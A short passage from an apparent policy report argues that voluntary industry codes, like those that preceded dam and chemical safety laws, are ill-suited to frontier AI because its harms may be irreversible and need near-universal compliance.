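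The possibility of irreversible harm from AI weakens almost every comparison with other industries. Governments often start with a voluntary code and pass a law if it fails, which assumes that society can survive the failure and learn from it. The chemical and nuclear industries wrote their codes after disasters. Wildeford cites a Pennsylvania dam that collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to the state's first dam safety law. Society might not get the chance to learn from an AI catastrophe, and Wildeford doubts that the usual path from voluntary standards to regulation is fast enough for AI.

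The RSPB considers voluntary schemes unsuitable for serious risks that are persistent, irreversible or poorly understood, or when success depends on nearly every company complying. This is the charity's judgement, which its scores could not test, but the reasoning applies well to frontier AI. If one uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, a code that 90% of developers follow may fail completely, although the same compliance rate would be good for an advertising code.
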